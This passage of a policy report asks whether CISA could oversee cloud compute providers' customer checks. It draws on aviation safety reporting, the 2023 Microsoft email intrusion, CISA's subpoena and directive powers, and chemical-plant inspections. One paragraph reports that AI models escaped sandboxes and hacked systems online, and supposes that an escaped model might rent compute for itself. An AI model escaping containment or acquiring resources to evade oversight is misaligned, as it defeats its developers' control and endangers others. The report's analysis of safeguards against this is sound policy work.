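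The number of reports rose about tenfold when NASA took over. Eisenbraun says the FAA had already offered to waive discipline in 1975, so immunity alone probably doesn't explain the increase. Who received the reports seems to have mattered too. AOPA, the pilots' association, says it helped build trust that legislation named NASA specifically, rather than any third party outside the FAA. But NASA also brought pilots' and controllers' organisations into the programme, and their support makes it hard to tell how much of the increase came from moving the reports to NASA.

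In 1976 and 1977 the FAA completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots but had to forgo another 116 because of the immunity. In 1979 its head, Langhorne Bond, proposed ending the immunity while keeping reports anonymous. John Burton, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the FAA, replied that about 28% of the halted cases had failed because the FAA did not check with NASA within the 45 days allowed.

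The president of the Air Line Pilots Association said of Bond's plan that nobody would give a detailed report and then let the FAA build a case from it. This misunderstood the plan, under which the FAA still would not have seen the reports. But pilots who misunderstood the protection might have stopped reporting anyway.

Bond and the aviation groups compromised by narrowing the waiver to people who reported within ten days and had no earlier violation. The FAA would still finish its investigation and could record a violation, but would not fine them or suspend their licences. People kept reporting, and the number of reports a year had risen from about 3,000 to 32,000 by 1997, according to *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997). NASA's *Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS)* puts the total so far at more than two million. Growth in air traffic must explain some of the increase,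 but narrower immunity did not end the programme.

The FAA later succeeded with programmes of its own. FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) describes one that lets an airline or repair station avoid enforcement by reporting its own violation. The violation must be inadvertent and must not raise doubts about whether the company is fit to operate. The company must report it immediately, before the FAA learns of it another way, stop it, and present a satisfactory plan to prevent another. A separate programme for airline and repair station employees, begun in 1997, had 262 participating operators by 2021. So a regulator can get companies to admit mistakes if it offers leniency they value, and they value it more when the regulator would otherwise punish them.

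CISA is now in something like NASA's position, because it receives information from companies in confidence and can't punish them, while Commerce is in the FAA's. Giving CISA the power to fine providers would end that separation. The parallel is weakest on anonymity. NASA can hide one pilot among thousands, but only a few companies rent out clusters of thousands of chips, so a detailed report about one of them would often identify it without a name. Removing names would therefore protect compute providers much less than it protects pilots, and providers would have to rely on limits on how officials could use a report.

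### Agencies abroad

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) publishes warnings and helps companies after attacks, and it also supervises operators of critical infrastructure, including large cloud and data centre operators. It can fine them or order them to fix failings. Since 2015, German law has required companies in regulated sectors to report serious incidents to the BSI. Companies may report only because they have to, so the number of reports can't show how much they trust the agency. European Union law also requires each member state to have a supervisor for these sectors, so German companies would face one even if the BSI only gave advice.

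Britain separates advice from enforcement. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises companies and helps them during incidents but cannot fine them. Other bodies enforce the rules, including the Information Commissioner's Office for cloud services. In 2023 the two agreed that the NCSC would not pass on what a company told it about an incident unless the company consented, and that the commissioner would consider a lower penalty for companies that sought the NCSC's help. The agreement is a useful model, though the NCSC's offer of access to GCHQ's intelligence may attract companies regardless of who enforces the rules.

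Singapore has gone furthest towards putting the cloud under a cyber agency. Its Cyber Security Agency already regulates the computer systems behind essential services, and the law has expressly covered virtual systems since 31 October 2025, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Cybersecurity Act amendments effective* (2025). Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Amendments to Cybersecurity Act 2018* explains that another part of the law lets the agency regulate designated major providers of cloud computing and data centre services. That part exempts smaller providers because they are more sensitive to the cost.

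The provisions on cloud providers were not yet in force in December 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Singapore key amendments to the Cybersecurity Act now in force* (2025). Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal guide, describes plans for a separate Digital Infrastructure Act and, in the meantime, advisory guidelines from another agency, the Infocomm Media Development Authority. Singapore therefore shows that a government can legislate such powers for a cyber agency, but offers no evidence yet of how cloud companies behave under them. The powers also concern the security and reliability of cloud services, and a provider could meet that standard without knowing much about who rents its chips.

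Better evidence about candour comes from Australia, where the main cyber agency does not regulate. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), an intelligence agency that also helps companies after attacks, told parliament in 2024 that companies were sending it fewer and less detailed incident reports. The decline was most noticeable among critical infrastructure operators. iTnews' *ASD sees "frequency, richness" of cyber info sharing fall away* reports that the agency attributed part of the decline to growing regulation, which had led companies to check what they had to report before sharing anything. A senior ASD official described a "relative decline" in voluntary reports, according to InnovationAus' *Falloff in cyber reports as businesses lawyer up*.

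ASD had a reason to stress the problem because it was asking for a new law at the time, and neither news report contains figures. Parliament passed the law in late 2024. When a company volunteers information about an incident, the law restricts government bodies from using it against the company in civil or regulatory proceedings. Regulators can still use their own powers to get the same information, as the Australian Signals Directorate (2024) tells companies.

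If ASD was right about the cause, companies can become less candid with one agency because of rules that other agencies enforce. That weakens the argument for protecting CISA's partnerships by making Commerce responsible for customer verification. Providers already face Commerce's November 2026 chip rule, and their lawyers may worry that something they tell CISA could prompt questions from Commerce.

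### Admitting a break-in and naming a customer

The objection that regulation would damage trust in CISA is most persuasive when a provider has to report its own failure. Suppose hackers have been inside a provider's network for a month and only the provider knows. Disclosure could bring lawsuits and drive customers away. CISA wants the first details within hours, however confused, while they can still help other companies. To get them, it needs engineers who are willing to guess and to admit what they missed. A threat of fines could make those engineers wait until they were sure.

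A provider that did its checks properly, however, admits no fault by handing over a customer identity record. An overseer can also test that record against bills and company registers, whereas nobody outside the provider can easily test an engineer's early account of a break-in.

Providers have other reasons to keep customer records to themselves. They want to keep the revenue and the customer's confidence, and they worry about losing business to foreign rivals. Goodwill towards CISA does little to overcome these concerns. A legal order can help with confidentiality, since the provider can tell its customer it had no choice. It might also help with the Stored Communications Act, because lawful process is one of the exceptions the Chamber mentioned. The Chamber doubted that Commerce had shown a legal basis for its reports on training runs, so Congress would do well to state the power explicitly.

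The objection is therefore much weaker when customer records are accurate than when they are wrong. A provider might discover, for example, that it has rented chips for a year to a barred company hiding behind a subsidiary. Telling the overseer would then mean admitting a possible violation, as an airline does when it reports missed maintenance. Leniency on the FAA's terms could encourage the provider to come forward if the mistake was inadvertent, but it would not help a provider that had suspected the truth and kept taking the money.

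The two kinds of information also overlap when a hacker takes over a genuine customer's account. The identity record is still correct, but someone else is using the machines. To find out who, the provider has to investigate a security failure, possibly its own. The overseer and CISA's incident responders would both want the findings. The Chamber expected hackers working for China, Iran, North Korea and Russia to use this method, so some of the most important cases could be of this kind.

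Even for ordinary customer records, a provider's lawyers might not distinguish between the CISA office that collects names and the one that helps with break-ins. The pilots' reaction in 1979 suggests that people can misread a protection when they distrust the agency offering it. With a wall inside CISA, providers would have to believe a promise like the one the FAA made in 1975, when most aviation groups refused to take part. The FAA's later programmes show that an enforcement agency can earn that trust, but the FAA had dealt with the same airlines for decades. Congress could instead give the power to fine to another agency, as with pipelines, where the Transportation Security Administration issues the binding orders. That would make CISA's promise easier to believe, but Australia's experience suggests that providers' lawyers would still worry about what they tell CISA.

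## What CISA knows about cloud operators and their customers

CISA has worked with the large cloud companies on security for years, and an overseer could use some of what it has learned. The agency coordinates both the information technology and communications sectors, so it deals with the companies that run data centres and the owners of the networks that connect them. It can ask providers' analysts about an attack through its joint planning group, and it joins the FBI and foreign agencies in publishing advisories that describe the traces cloud customers should look for. Nearly all of this work concerns intruders, and a provider's paying customers come up mainly when one of them attacks somebody or is attacked.

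### The government's own cloud accounts

CISA has more detailed information about the cloud accounts that civilian federal agencies use themselves than about any others. Agencies generally buy cloud services that have passed a security assessment under FedRAMP, a program run by the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing office. CISA advises the program. A FedRAMP file describes how a provider protects a service, and the provider has no reason to list its other customers there.

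Binding Operational Directive 25-01, a cybersecurity order to civilian agencies, gives CISA more direct information. CISA (2024) announced it in December 2024, citing the risk from badly configured cloud accounts. Each agency had to identify its cloud tenants (its separate spaces inside shared cloud services, each with its own users and settings), run assessment tools on them and adopt CISA's baseline settings. One baseline, for example, is to block old login methods that can't handle multi-factor authentication. CISA developed the baselines after pilots with 13 agencies, according to CyberScoop's *CISA delivers new directive to agencies on securing cloud environments*.

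CISA's *BOD 25-01* binds federal agencies, exempts national security systems, and places no duties on cloud providers. When CISA issued it, the only final baselines were for Microsoft's email and office software, according to the directive's implementation guidance. Microsoft rents out AI computing power through a different service, Azure. CISA can learn from the assessments that an agency left an old login method switched on, but it learns nothing about a private company that rents 5,000 chips.

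### How hackers got into Microsoft's email service

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government broke into the mailboxes of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. It took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. It also broke into the mailbox of Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, whose department proposed seven months later that cloud companies check their customers. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The board was a panel of officials and private experts that DHS used to investigate major cyber incidents.

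When someone logs in to Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, an identity system issues a token that the mail server accepts as proof of who they are. The system signs each token with a secret key. The hackers, whom Microsoft calls Storm-0558, had obtained a key that Microsoft created in 2016, so they could make their own tokens. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how they got the key.

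Two mistakes made the stolen key more useful than it should have been. Microsoft replaced the keys for consumer accounts by hand, and it stopped doing so in 2021 after a major outage linked to the procedure, so a key it had meant to retire in March 2021 still worked in 2023. The business mail system also accepted this key, which was meant only for consumer mailboxes, because Microsoft had started listing consumer and business keys in one place without properly updating the software that told them apart. The key and this flaw together let the group open almost any Exchange Online mailbox in the world.

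### Why the logs mattered

The State Department noticed the intrusion before Microsoft did. Its security staff had written an alert, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", that searched a log called MailItemsAccessed for unusual mailbox access. The alert went off on 16 June 2023, and the staff contacted Microsoft the same day. They could see the log only because the department paid for a premium licence. The Cyber Safety Review Board heard that few other victims, if any, had bought one, and that few organisations analysed the log in detail even when they had it.

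The Commerce Department had no such licence. Microsoft told it about the intrusion on 23 June and at first dated the theft to 21 June, but later logs showed that the hackers had had access since 6 June. Commerce switched on the better logging, which recorded only what happened from then on. It also asked Microsoft for the internal records behind the warning and received some, but too few for a complete assessment.

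CISA also depended on records kept by others. Its staff were already at the State Department on a routine search for intruders when they switched to responding to this intrusion. They tried to reproduce the attack but could not forge a token without the stolen key. They then tested with tokens they had generated themselves and found that reading mail this way would have left entries in the MailItemsAccessed log. Any organisation with that log could therefore detect a repeat of the attack, and CISA told agencies what to look for.

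Microsoft had a long relationship with CISA but put off contacting the agency until the company was surer of the facts, according to the Cyber Safety Review Board. CISA approached Microsoft first. Microsoft then confirmed that it had watched CISA reproduce the attack from a test account in Microsoft's cloud. After that, Microsoft gave CISA detailed briefings and limited access to its evidence about the hackers' servers.

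This delay complicates the argument that companies confide in CISA because it can't punish them. CISA could not fine Microsoft in 2023, but Microsoft still waited. Concern about lawsuits, customers' reactions and embarrassment may have been enough to make it cautious.

### The names behind the accounts

Microsoft knew whose accounts the hackers had targeted, but laws and contracts limited what it could tell the government without the victims' consent. It gave the FBI a list of affected US accounts on 10 July, more than three weeks after the State Department's call. Some victims were government employees whose personal accounts the hackers had entered. Microsoft could not at first name them to their employers, and it recommended that the government get a warrant.

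The hackers were also customers, running part of the operation from a virtual private server, a small slice of a machine that a US company had rented out. On 21 June the government served a legal demand on that company and obtained a copy of the server's disk, which CISA and the FBI each analysed. The State Department later found another compromised account by examining a seized server.

This is close to the problem behind the 2021 order on cloud customers. To the server company, the attacker was an ordinary paying customer until a victim noticed the attack. The government got the disk only after that, through legal compulsion, and CISA's analysts could then interpret it.

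### What public criticism achieved

DHS announced the board's review in August 2023. The board had 12 members, eight of them federal officials, including the head of CISA's cybersecurity division. It could not issue subpoenas or impose fines, so it relied on companies to answer its questions. Twenty organisations did, including Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. In April 2024 the board published its report, concluding that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Associated Press, in a report carried by Fortune (2024), called the review a "scathing indictment".

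The criticism of Microsoft was hard to dismiss because its competitors were already running safer systems. Where it could, Google kept a database of the tokens it had issued, which let it reject forged ones. Each of Amazon's signatures authorised only one specific action.

The clearest result was that Microsoft corrected a blog post. The post, published in September 2023, said that the hackers had probably found the key in a crash dump, a snapshot that a computer saves when a program fails. Microsoft soon realised that it had no evidence of a dump containing the key. It admitted this to the board in November but left the post unchanged. When the board asked about its plans, Microsoft said that an explanation would disclose legally privileged advice. After further questions it corrected the post on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the finished report.

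Microsoft also made larger changes, but the board was not responsible for all of them. In July 2023, after talks with CISA and before the board's review began, Microsoft promised customers more detailed logs at no extra charge. In November it announced its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme. A few days after the board's report came out, Rob Joyce, a board member who had led cybersecurity at the National Security Agency (NSA), wrote that he saw significant effort to improve old systems (Joyce (2024), in *Cyber Safety Review Board*). A month later Microsoft tied part of its senior executives' pay to security.

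CISA did not get the lasting arrangements that the board wanted. The board recommended that CISA review every year which security practices the government's main cloud providers had adopted, and publish the results, naming any company that refused to answer. It also asked providers to report every suspected attack by a foreign state on their systems, even where no law required it, and suggested that the government write this duty into its contracts. The annual review would have given CISA regular information about the providers' security, but CISA does not appear to have published one.

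In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed another breach, in which a group the US government ties to Russia's foreign intelligence service had entered its corporate email. The stolen messages included correspondence with federal agencies, some of it containing login details. CISA's Emergency Directive 24-02, dated the same day the board's report came out, told affected agencies to examine the stolen messages and reset any exposed logins. CISA could order the agencies to do this, but it relied on Microsoft's agreement to provide a list of the stolen messages.

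Public criticism would probably do less to improve providers' checks on their customers. The Exchange Online intrusion had famous victims, an investigation that journalists could recount, and rivals with visibly better systems. When a provider rents chips to a company with a hidden owner, there is no obvious victim to complain. The board could criticise Microsoft because the State Department had caught the hackers, but an overseer of customer checks would often have to discover the violation itself.

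### The end of the board

In January 2025 the new administration dismissed the members of DHS's advisory committees, including the review board. The board was then investigating Salt Typhoon, a Chinese intrusion into American telephone and broadband networks (Puri, 2026, *US Hacked After Trump Fires Cyber Security Board*, an activist newsletter post). CISA thereby lost a forum where officials could question a cloud company for months and publish their assessment of its answers.

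Two proposed replacements are before Congress. Senator Ed Markey proposed a board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks and oversight failures at AI companies, according to CyberScoop's *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (2026). In November 2026, during a run of technology outages, members of both parties proposed a cyber and AI review board. Lawmakers also want closer coordination between CISA and technology providers, according to DiMolfetta's *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board* (2026). Either board could investigate a provider after something had gone wrong, but routine checks on customers have to happen beforehand.

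### Overseeing a supplier

The government runs much of its own work on the clouds that an overseer would police. In the Exchange Online case, federal agencies needed Microsoft to close the security hole, identify the victims and hand over evidence while the company was itself under inquiry. This problem would be especially serious for CISA because it is responsible for helping to secure the agencies' networks. It might need help from Microsoft's engineers soon after fining the company for poor customer checks.

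The most severe threats, such as cutting a large provider off from federal business, would be hard to carry out. Losing the provider would disrupt the agencies that CISA is supposed to protect, and moving their email and data elsewhere could take years. A provider that knows this may not take the threat seriously. A fine is more credible because the service keeps running.

The government also has some influence over cloud providers because it buys so much from them. Its contracts can require reports, and FedRAMP can demand better logs before it approves a service. The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended both, along with special reviews of approved services after serious incidents. CISA would share this influence with the White House budget office, the General Services Administration and the agencies that sign the contracts. Contract terms about customer checks wouldn't apply to compute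 providers that don't sell to the government.

The conflict is a weak reason to prefer Commerce, which was itself a victim of the 2023 intrusion and could not see its own historical logs. Dependence also did not keep officials quiet in 2024, when a board with eight federal members published a report that harshly criticized one of the government's main suppliers. But that was a single report about a spectacular failure, and an overseer would have to be willing to confront the same supplier repeatedly over routine paperwork.

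### CISA and the AI companies

AI developers are among the biggest renters of computing power, so they could tell CISA about the market from the customer's side. In 2026 CISA's contacts with them were mainly about AI models that can find and exploit software flaws.

In April Anthropic withheld its Mythos Preview model from the public because of its hacking ability. The company briefed CISA and the Commerce Department on the risks, according to Axios' *Anthropic holds Mythos model due to hacking risks* (2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that two weeks later CISA still had no access, although Anthropic had given the model to more than 40 companies and organisations. The NSA was using it, and Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models, reportedly was too.

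White House officials then discussed having CISA coordinate Mythos scans across federal agencies (Washington Technology, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*, 2026). CISA reportedly received full access around the second week of June, two months after the briefing, but without clear White House guidance on how to use it (DiMolfetta, *CISA now has full Mythos Preview access, people familiar say*, 2026). By July it was reportedly scanning government code for bugs (Stanciuc, *US cyber agency is using Anthropic's Mythos to audit government code*, 2026). An anonymous source quoted by CPO Magazine said a CISA team that also carries out practice attacks on other agencies was doing the work and had already found many flaws.

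CISA has a more formal role in testing AI models. A White House order makes it jointly responsible with the Treasury and the NSA for setting up a classified process to assess them, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that doubts CISA has the capacity for the job. CISA's acting director has also spoken of plans for a centre where AI companies would share threat information, though officials were still considering several options when Cybersecurity Dive reported this. In July the White House announced a group to connect AI developers with essential services such as hospitals and banks, so that they could share information about the flaws that advanced models find and respond to them (Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)).

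In October, CISA and the NSA led work on guidance for developers of the most advanced AI models on keeping them inside sandboxes, the closed environments where developers test them. The guidance followed cases in which models escaped and hacked systems on the open internet. It is voluntary, but CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026) describes it as the government's most detailed on the subject. Egan and Heim raised the possibility that an escaped model might try to rent computing power for itself. If one did, the provider's identity check would be a second barrier after the sandbox.

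CISA's standing in this field is still uncertain. By November officials had left it out of public discussions of the White House's AI task force, and experts warned that the group could struggle to work with infrastructure operators without CISA (Geller 2026, *As the White House touts its AI task force*). The agency may be doing more in private. But CyberScoop, in an article about a proposal to make CISA the lead agency for a new AI sector, reports that Commerce and the Treasury have had more prominent roles in shaping AI policy under Trump.

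*Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier, 2026) notes that leading AI companies already voluntarily let Commerce's CAISI test their models. It suggests that they do so two or three weeks before release and that CAISI tell CISA about any dangerous hacking ability. If CISA's director found that a significant incident was likely to occur imminently, the agency could draw on an existing emergency fund to help companies and local governments prepare. Under this proposal, CISA would learn from CAISI what a finished model can do shortly before its release, but an overseer of cloud compute would want to know about the cluster months earlier, when the developer ordered it.

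### The records an overseer needs

CISA's existing ties cover the last two kinds of information in this table far better than the first five.

| Information | Who has it | What CISA receives through these ties |
|---|---|---|
| The customer's verified identity | The provider | Names in some attack investigations |
| Who owns or controls the customer | The provider, if it has checked | No regular supply |
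| How many chips the customer rents, where and for how long | The provider's billing staff | No regular supply |
| The customer's orders from other providers | Each provider separately | No regular supply |
| What the customer is training | The customer | Whatever an AI developer volunteers |
| Attacks from rented machines | The provider's security staff | Tips, and evidence from investigations |
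| Settings on agencies' cloud accounts | Federal agencies | Assessment results under Directive 25-01 |

Better relations with cloud providers would not fill most of the gaps in CISA's knowledge, because CISA talks to their security staff, who look for hostile traffic. Sales, billing and compliance staff hold the ownership papers and chip orders, and they have little reason to deal with a cyber defence agency.

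CISA's experience would be most useful for checking whether the customer who passed an identity check is still the one using the account. Storm-0558 used forged tokens to pass as a legitimate user. To investigate a similar case on an AI cluster, an overseer would need logs of who logged in, from where and what they did. The Cyber Safety Review Board wanted a CISA-led task force to agree on a minimum standard for cloud logs, with providers keeping them for at least six months at no extra charge. The proposed standard concerns access to customers' data, so it would help an overseer spot a hijacked account. The overseer would need other records to establish ownership and the size of an order.

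## CISA's record with subpoenas, directives and inspections

CISA learns some customers' names while investigating attacks. In 2021 Congress also gave it the legal power to demand them, but only to find and warn the owners of vulnerable machines. This is the closest power CISA has to customer verification. It can also give orders to civilian federal agencies, and until 2023 it could inspect chemical plants and have their workers checked against the terrorist watchlist. Its record with these powers is the best available evidence of how it performs when it does not depend on consent.

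### Why CISA asked for a subpoena

CISA's analysts scan the internet for equipment that hackers could take over, such as the controllers that open valves at a water plant. A scan shows a device's numerical internet address but often not who owns it. In 2019 CISA asked Congress for subpoena authority. It cited its own scans and results from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, which showed 82,000 industrial control devices open to the internet (Nextgov, *Why CISA wants subpoena authority to probe cyber risks*, 2019).

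The company that provides the internet connection usually knows who the owner is. But the Electronic Communications Privacy Act generally stops it from telling the government without legal process, as CISA's *CY2022 Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Year in Review* (2023) explains. The restriction also covers "remote computing services", so it affects cloud companies too. (The Stored Communications Act, which the US Chamber of Commerce cited against Commerce's 2024 draft, is part of the same law.)

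Police can demand customer records, but they generally need an open investigation first, and having a badly secured pump controller is not a crime. CISA told lawmakers that police would therefore usually be unable to help it find the controller's owner unless someone had specifically threatened to break in. Congress granted CISA the subpoena power in the defence authorization act for fiscal 2021, which became law on 1 January 2021.

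### From a vulnerable device to its owner

An administrative subpoena is a legal demand for records that an agency issues without first going to a judge. Under the U.S. Code's *National cybersecurity and communications integration center*, CISA may issue one only after it has found a specific security vulnerability in an internet-connected system and has tried on its own, without success, to identify the owner. It must also have reason to believe that the vulnerability relates to critical infrastructure and affects equipment commonly used for industrial, commercial, scientific or government work. Home computers, phones and household routers don't count.

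An analyst who wants a subpoena assesses the risk and then writes a request. The analyst's branch chief, CISA's lawyers and its privacy office review the request, according to CISA's *Privacy Review of Administrative Subpoenas* (2022). CISA then consults the FBI to avoid interfering with a criminal investigation. Under an internal order, CISA's *Administrative Subpoena for Vulnerability Notification Function* (2023), staff must follow up if the FBI has not replied within 72 hours. Finally, a CISA official adds a cryptographic signature, which the subpoena needs to be valid and which lets the provider confirm that it is genuine.

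Each subpoena can cover up to 20 devices. CISA can use it to request the customer's name, address, and telephone or other subscriber number, as well as which services the customer has used and for how long. Congress took these categories from an existing federal list of basic customer records but left out connection records and means of payment. The law protects providers from being sued for answering a subpoena.

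Once CISA identifies the owner, it has seven days to tell them about the subpoena and the vulnerability. It must also tell them that they don't have to reply or deal with CISA again, according to CISA's *Subpoena Process*. If the device turns out to be unrelated to critical infrastructure, CISA must destroy the non-public information as soon as it has warned the owner. It must delete personal information within six months unless the person agrees to let CISA keep it longer.

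CISA may use what it learns only for cybersecurity. It can share the owner's identity with another agency in a few situations, chiefly when the same vulnerability has led to a cyber incident and the other agency needs the name to act. The owner normally has to consent.

A provider that refuses to answer a subpoena faces no fine from CISA. CISA's director can ask the Attorney General to enforce the subpoena in federal court, and the Justice Department decides whether to do so.

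### What the subpoenas have achieved

CISA issued its first two subpoenas in 2021 and would not name the companies that received them, CyberScoop reported. Easterly told a House hearing later that year that the total had reached about 35, according to SC Media's *Easterly details how CISA has used its subpoena power*. By the end of the year, analysts had started work on 70 subpoenas, and CISA had issued 47 of them.

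CISA's privacy office reviewed all 70 subpoenas and found that staff had followed the rules. Because the records were incomplete, the office could not at first tell whether people had agreed to let CISA keep their details, and it recommended better documentation. The review was internal, although the reviewers did not normally work on subpoenas.

The most detailed figures cover 2022, when CISA issued 122 subpoenas about 544 devices. By the end of the year, providers had not answered 21 of these, which covered 52 devices. Through the other 101, CISA identified the owner or operator of every device they covered. For 118 devices, this was someone outside critical infrastructure or someone running a honeypot, a decoy that imitates a vulnerable machine to attract hackers. The remaining 374 devices, which had 162 owners, were the kind CISA was looking for.

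Including devices it followed up on from the year before, CISA warned 177 owners about 423 devices. Of those owners, 109 never responded. CISA then checked the devices on Shodan, and 116 of the 423, or about 27%, no longer appeared to be exposed. CISA acknowledges that a device can disappear from Shodan for reasons other than a fix, so some of those owners may not have fixed anything.

In September 2022 CISA moved the job of contacting owners from headquarters to its regional offices, whose staff already knew many local companies. CISA says owners responded much better in 2023. It reported that more than 690 vulnerable devices were found and fixed that year, according to Industrial Cyber's *CISA’s 2023 Year in Review highlights efforts to safeguard critical infrastructure*. CISA's *2024 Year in Review* gives a figure of more than 1,200 but doesn't make clear whether it covers one year or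 every year since 2021. Neither figure measures how many subpoenas CISA needed.

CISA was therefore good at finding owners when it could compel an answer, but much less successful at getting them to act, which the law gave it no power to require. Some owners may have ignored the warnings because they mistook them for a scam or lacked the staff to deal with them.

### Why the power stops short of compute customers

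An overseer could reuse much of this system. The subpoena lets the government obtain customers' names that privacy law would otherwise withhold, and it protects the provider that complies. CISA also has trained staff and a working arrangement with the FBI. If a water utility ran vulnerable control software on a rented server, CISA could presumably require the compute provider to identify the utility.

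CISA would have no vulnerability to justify a subpoena for the name of a company that rents 5,000 chips to train a model. Even if the company's systems had one, CISA could demand the name only to warn the company. The seven-day notice would then alert a customer hiding its ownership that the government had asked about it. CISA also could not give the name to Commerce to enforce export controls, since that is not a cybersecurity purpose.

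CISA's subpoenas would yield too little information to oversee cloud compute customers, because CISA can't use them to demand the payment details, beneficial owners or training-run reports that Commerce's 2024 draft rule covered.

A subpoena also retrieves only what a provider already has on file. An internet provider usually knows the physical address its line serves, but a compute customer can connect from anywhere and give the name of a shell company. According to the privacy review, the quality of the information CISA receives depends on the companies that supply it. To verify customers, providers would have to be required to collect the right facts and check them before any subpoena arrives.

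Congress took care not to create such a duty in 2021. The act states that its subpoena provisions give neither DHS nor any other agency new authority to regulate the cybersecurity of privately owned critical infrastructure. Congress created a separate subpoena in 2022, in the U.S. Code's *Noncompliance with required reporting*, but it is for companies that fail to report a serious cyber incident, so it would not apply to ordinary customers either.

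To adapt the 2021 power, Congress would have to drop the requirement for a vulnerability, extend the power to ownership and usage records, let CISA delay telling the customer, and let it share the results with whichever agency enforces the rules. The number of demands would probably be manageable. CISA issued about ten subpoenas a month in 2022, each with several layers of review, and Egan and Heim expected only a few customers to far exceed a sensible threshold. But each case would take more work, because tracing a company's owners through several countries is harder than matching an internet address to a subscriber.

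### Orders to federal agencies

CISA's binding operational directives look stronger. The Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 defines such a directive as a "compulsory direction" to an agency, and lets DHS issue them in consultation with the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). CISA writes them for the department. Directives set requirements and deadlines for civilian agencies, and CISA tracks their progress through automated data and the agencies' own reports. A 2021 directive, for example, created a public list of software flaws that hackers are known to be using, with a deadline for agencies to fix each one.

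Most civilian agencies did not fully comply with Directive 25-01 on time, even though its settings for their cloud accounts are mandatory. *Watchdog finds most agencies failed to meet CISA cloud security orders* (Starks, 2026) reports that the DHS inspector general, the department's internal watchdog, examined 102 agencies and found that 88 had not adopted all the settings by the June 2025 deadline. In February 2026, 78 still had not. The missing settings included multi-factor authentication and the blocking of outdated login methods.

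The inspector general's September 2026 report, OIG-26-30, concluded that CISA "lacks the authority necessary to require full and timely implementation" of its directives. CISA did not respond to the report.

The figures may understate compliance, because an agency that adopted every setting except one counts as a failure, just like an agency that adopted none. The number of failing agencies also fell by ten in about eight months, although the inspector general wrote that compliance had not improved. Still, eight months after the deadline, most agencies had not adopted all the required settings, and the missing ones were basic.

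Agencies also neglect orders from offices more powerful than CISA. OMB, which oversees their budgets, told them to complete inventories of their networked devices by September 2024. Two years after that deadline, only seven of 22 large agencies had met all of OMB's requirements, according to *Internet of Things* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The agencies blamed technical problems, limited resources and competing priorities. GAO also criticised OMB for not issuing guidance for fiscal 2026, which left agencies without a clear timetable.

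So the poor results for Directive 25-01 are weak evidence that CISA is unusually bad at giving orders. They do show that an order achieves less when ignoring it has no consequences. CISA can't fine other agencies or cut their budgets, though it can complain to OMB and Congress and offer technical help.

*Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, by Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) at the research institute RAND, reaches a similar conclusion from a study of seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs capable leadership and staff, clear requirements, and ways to check compliance and enforce the requirements. Regimes that were weak in any of these areas achieved less compliance. CISA's cloud directive had detailed requirements and tools for checking compliance, but no real enforcement.

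Some outside experts still want CISA to issue more directives. In October 2026, two weeks after the inspector general's report, a coalition urged CISA to write one on the federal government's operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. Hackers had attacked such systems in the water sector that summer, according to *Here's how experts think CISA should tell agencies to protect OT* (Starks, 2026).

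A directive can't bind a cloud company, but it can make the company lose federal customers. In September 2017, DHS ordered civilian agencies to find and remove software made by Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, because it feared the Russian government could exploit the software. Kaspersky sued and lost. Agencies can drop an antivirus program far more easily than they can drop a large cloud provider, so a similar order would be a credible threat mainly against a small compute provider with a few federal customers.

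### How the government inspected chemical plants

The chemical-plant programme, CFATS, gave CISA its main experience of regulating private companies. Congress authorised it in 2006 because it feared that terrorists might attack a chemical plant or steal materials from one. CISA's predecessor office ran the programme for its first 11 years, so the early failures and most of the recovery came before CISA existed under that name.

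DHS listed more than 300 dangerous chemicals. Any site that held more than a set amount of one of them had to fill in an online survey, and DHS used the answers to decide whether the site was high-risk. It put high-risk sites into four tiers, with the most dangerous in tier 1. Each of these sites then wrote a security plan to meet 18 standards on matters such as fences, deliveries, computer security and background checks. DHS expected more of sites in the more dangerous tiers. It could not legally reject a plan for lacking a particular measure, so a site could propose cameras even if an inspector preferred guards.

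Inspectors visited each site before DHS approved its plan and returned later to check whether the site was following the plan. DHS could fine a site that disobeyed an order, at first by up to $25,000 a day, and could order it to stop operating.

The programme also had its own rules to keep these compulsory submissions secret, and an overseer of cloud customers could copy them.

### The backlog and the recovery

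By the end of 2011, more than four years after the rules came out, DHS had not approved any security plans. An internal memo that leaked to the press that December described poorly trained inspectors, staff in jobs they weren't qualified for, and no settled way of reviewing plans. In April 2013 GAO counted about 3,120 plans waiting for review. DHS expected to approve 30 to 40 a month, so GAO estimated the backlog would take seven to nine years to clear, not including return visits to check that sites were doing what they had promised.

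By July 2015 the outlook was much better, and GAO estimated that DHS could finish reviewing the roughly 900 remaining plans in nine to 12 months. DHS had simplified its reviews, and a law passed in December 2014 had authorised the programme for four years after a series of short extensions.

The follow-up visits had barely started by then. GAO looked at inspections of 69 sites and found that 34 were not fully following their approved plans. It also found that DHS had no documented procedure for dealing with noncompliant sites.

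DHS had also relied too heavily on what companies told it, without checking it. Sites with toxic chemicals had to calculate how far a release could spread, and DHS used that distance to help decide whether they were high-risk. GAO estimated that 44% of these sites had got the distance wrong, though not necessarily deliberately.

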